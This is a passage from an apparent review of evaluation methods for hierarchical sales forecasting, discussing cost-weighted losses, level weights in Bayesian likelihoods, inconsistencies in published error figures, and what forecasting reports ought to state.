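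According to the paper's text, SLOTH's task cost is 36.8% better than the MAE network's, and its prediction accuracy is 53.2% better than the second network's, but the figure caption swaps the two percentages. The text is more explicit about what each number measures, so 36.8% is probably the reduction in task cost. Under either version, SLOTH reduces the task cost by more than a third compared with the MAE network.

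The second network had about the same task cost as SLOTH, which suggests that the saving comes mostly from training on the cost, not from SLOTH's architecture. SLOTH was more accurate than that network, however.

The penalties are invented, and they do not quite match their description. Zhou and colleagues say that costs are lower at the upper levels, but $c_u$ and $c_o$ are higher there and only $q$ is lower, so a forecast that is too high costs more on the total than on a department if the error is under about 27 units and less if it is over. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy and cost can rank networks differently, but it does not show how much a real retailer would save.

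### Putting the weights into training

An organisation that knows which levels matter can use the weights to train a method as well as to judge it. Sprangers and colleagues did this with a loss that adds up squared errors over the whole hierarchy. If $e_i$ is the error on series $i$, $m_i$ the number of bottom-level series it contains and $L$ the number of levels, the loss for one period is

$$\sum_i \frac{e_i^2}{2\,L\,m_i}$$

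The method forecasts only the bottom level and sums the results. The derivative of the loss with respect to one product's forecast is then the mean error of the product's group at each level, averaged over the levels. With two levels, if one product's forecast is 4 units too high but the errors of all the products average zero, the derivative is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If every forecast is 4 units too high, the derivative is 4. Training therefore corrects errors that many products share more strongly than errors that cancel in the total.

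On the M5 data this reduced RMSE over all series by 13%, but the gain depended on the choice of levels. RMSE was 5% higher than with ordinary training when Sprangers and colleagues trained with a random hierarchy instead of the real one, and 33% higher when they added weeks, months and years as levels.

Sprangers and colleagues also tested the loss on about five million products at bol, a European online retailer. It reduced MAE by about 10% compared with the company's existing loss, but ordinary squared error also did well. They think squared error did well because the test used only four levels, which makes the two losses more alike.

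*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, from June 2026, applies weights to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a statistical model. Raising the likelihood of one level to the power $\lambda$ has the same effect as counting each observation on that level $\lambda$ times. The study forecasts monthly tourism in Australia by region and purpose of travel. One version of the model gives extra weight to the national total and another to the totals for the four purposes. The table gives the RMSE of each version and of the model without level weights.

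| Level | No level weights | Extra weight on the national total | Extra weight on the purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 1,884 | **1,764** | 1,785 |
| Purposes of travel | 707 | 682 | **675** |

Each weighted version has the lowest RMSE of the study's eight models on its chosen level. The gains are 6% and 5% over the same model without weights, but only about 1% over the best unweighted model. The extra weight also made the forecasts less coherent. Giving the national total extra weight raised the average gap between the national forecast and the sum of the regional ones from 68 to 235.

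The method did not work as well in a simulation with three levels. Of the eight models, the one with extra weight on the top level had the highest RMSE at that level, 12.94, compared with 12.85 for the same model without weights, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Extra weight on the bottom level gave the lowest RMSE at that level, 5.79. By design, the model differed from the process that generated the data. It fitted the top level worse than the bottom, and giving a level more weight does not help much if the model describes that level poorly.

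### What a report has to state

A ranking can be impossible to check even when a paper reports many error figures. Sprangers and colleagues list absolute and relative errors for several methods on M5. Exponential smoothing has the lowest MAE in the table, at 1.63, compared with 2.20 for LightGBM with ordinary training and 2.10 for LightGBM with the loss over all levels. Yet by relative MAE, exponential smoothing ranks behind LightGBM with the new loss, at 1.07 against 0.95. Dividing 1.63 by the 2.20 of ordinary LightGBM gives 0.74, not 1.07, and no single benchmark value reproduces all the relative figures. LightGBM has the lowest RMSE, both absolute and relative.

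To check a ranking across a hierarchy, readers need the following:

- The exact formula, including what it divides by. The name alone is not enough, since Huard and colleagues' "MAPE" is a version of WMAPE.
- Where the averaging takes place (over all the data, per series or per period), and whether the figures are in units or money.
- What happens to zeros, and how many forecasts this affects on each level.
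- The number of series, the total volume and every method's error for each level. The volumes reveal incomplete levels, and the errors allow readers to try other weights.
- The uncertainty of the differences between methods, preferably from several test windows. For neural networks, the spread between training runs is also necessary.
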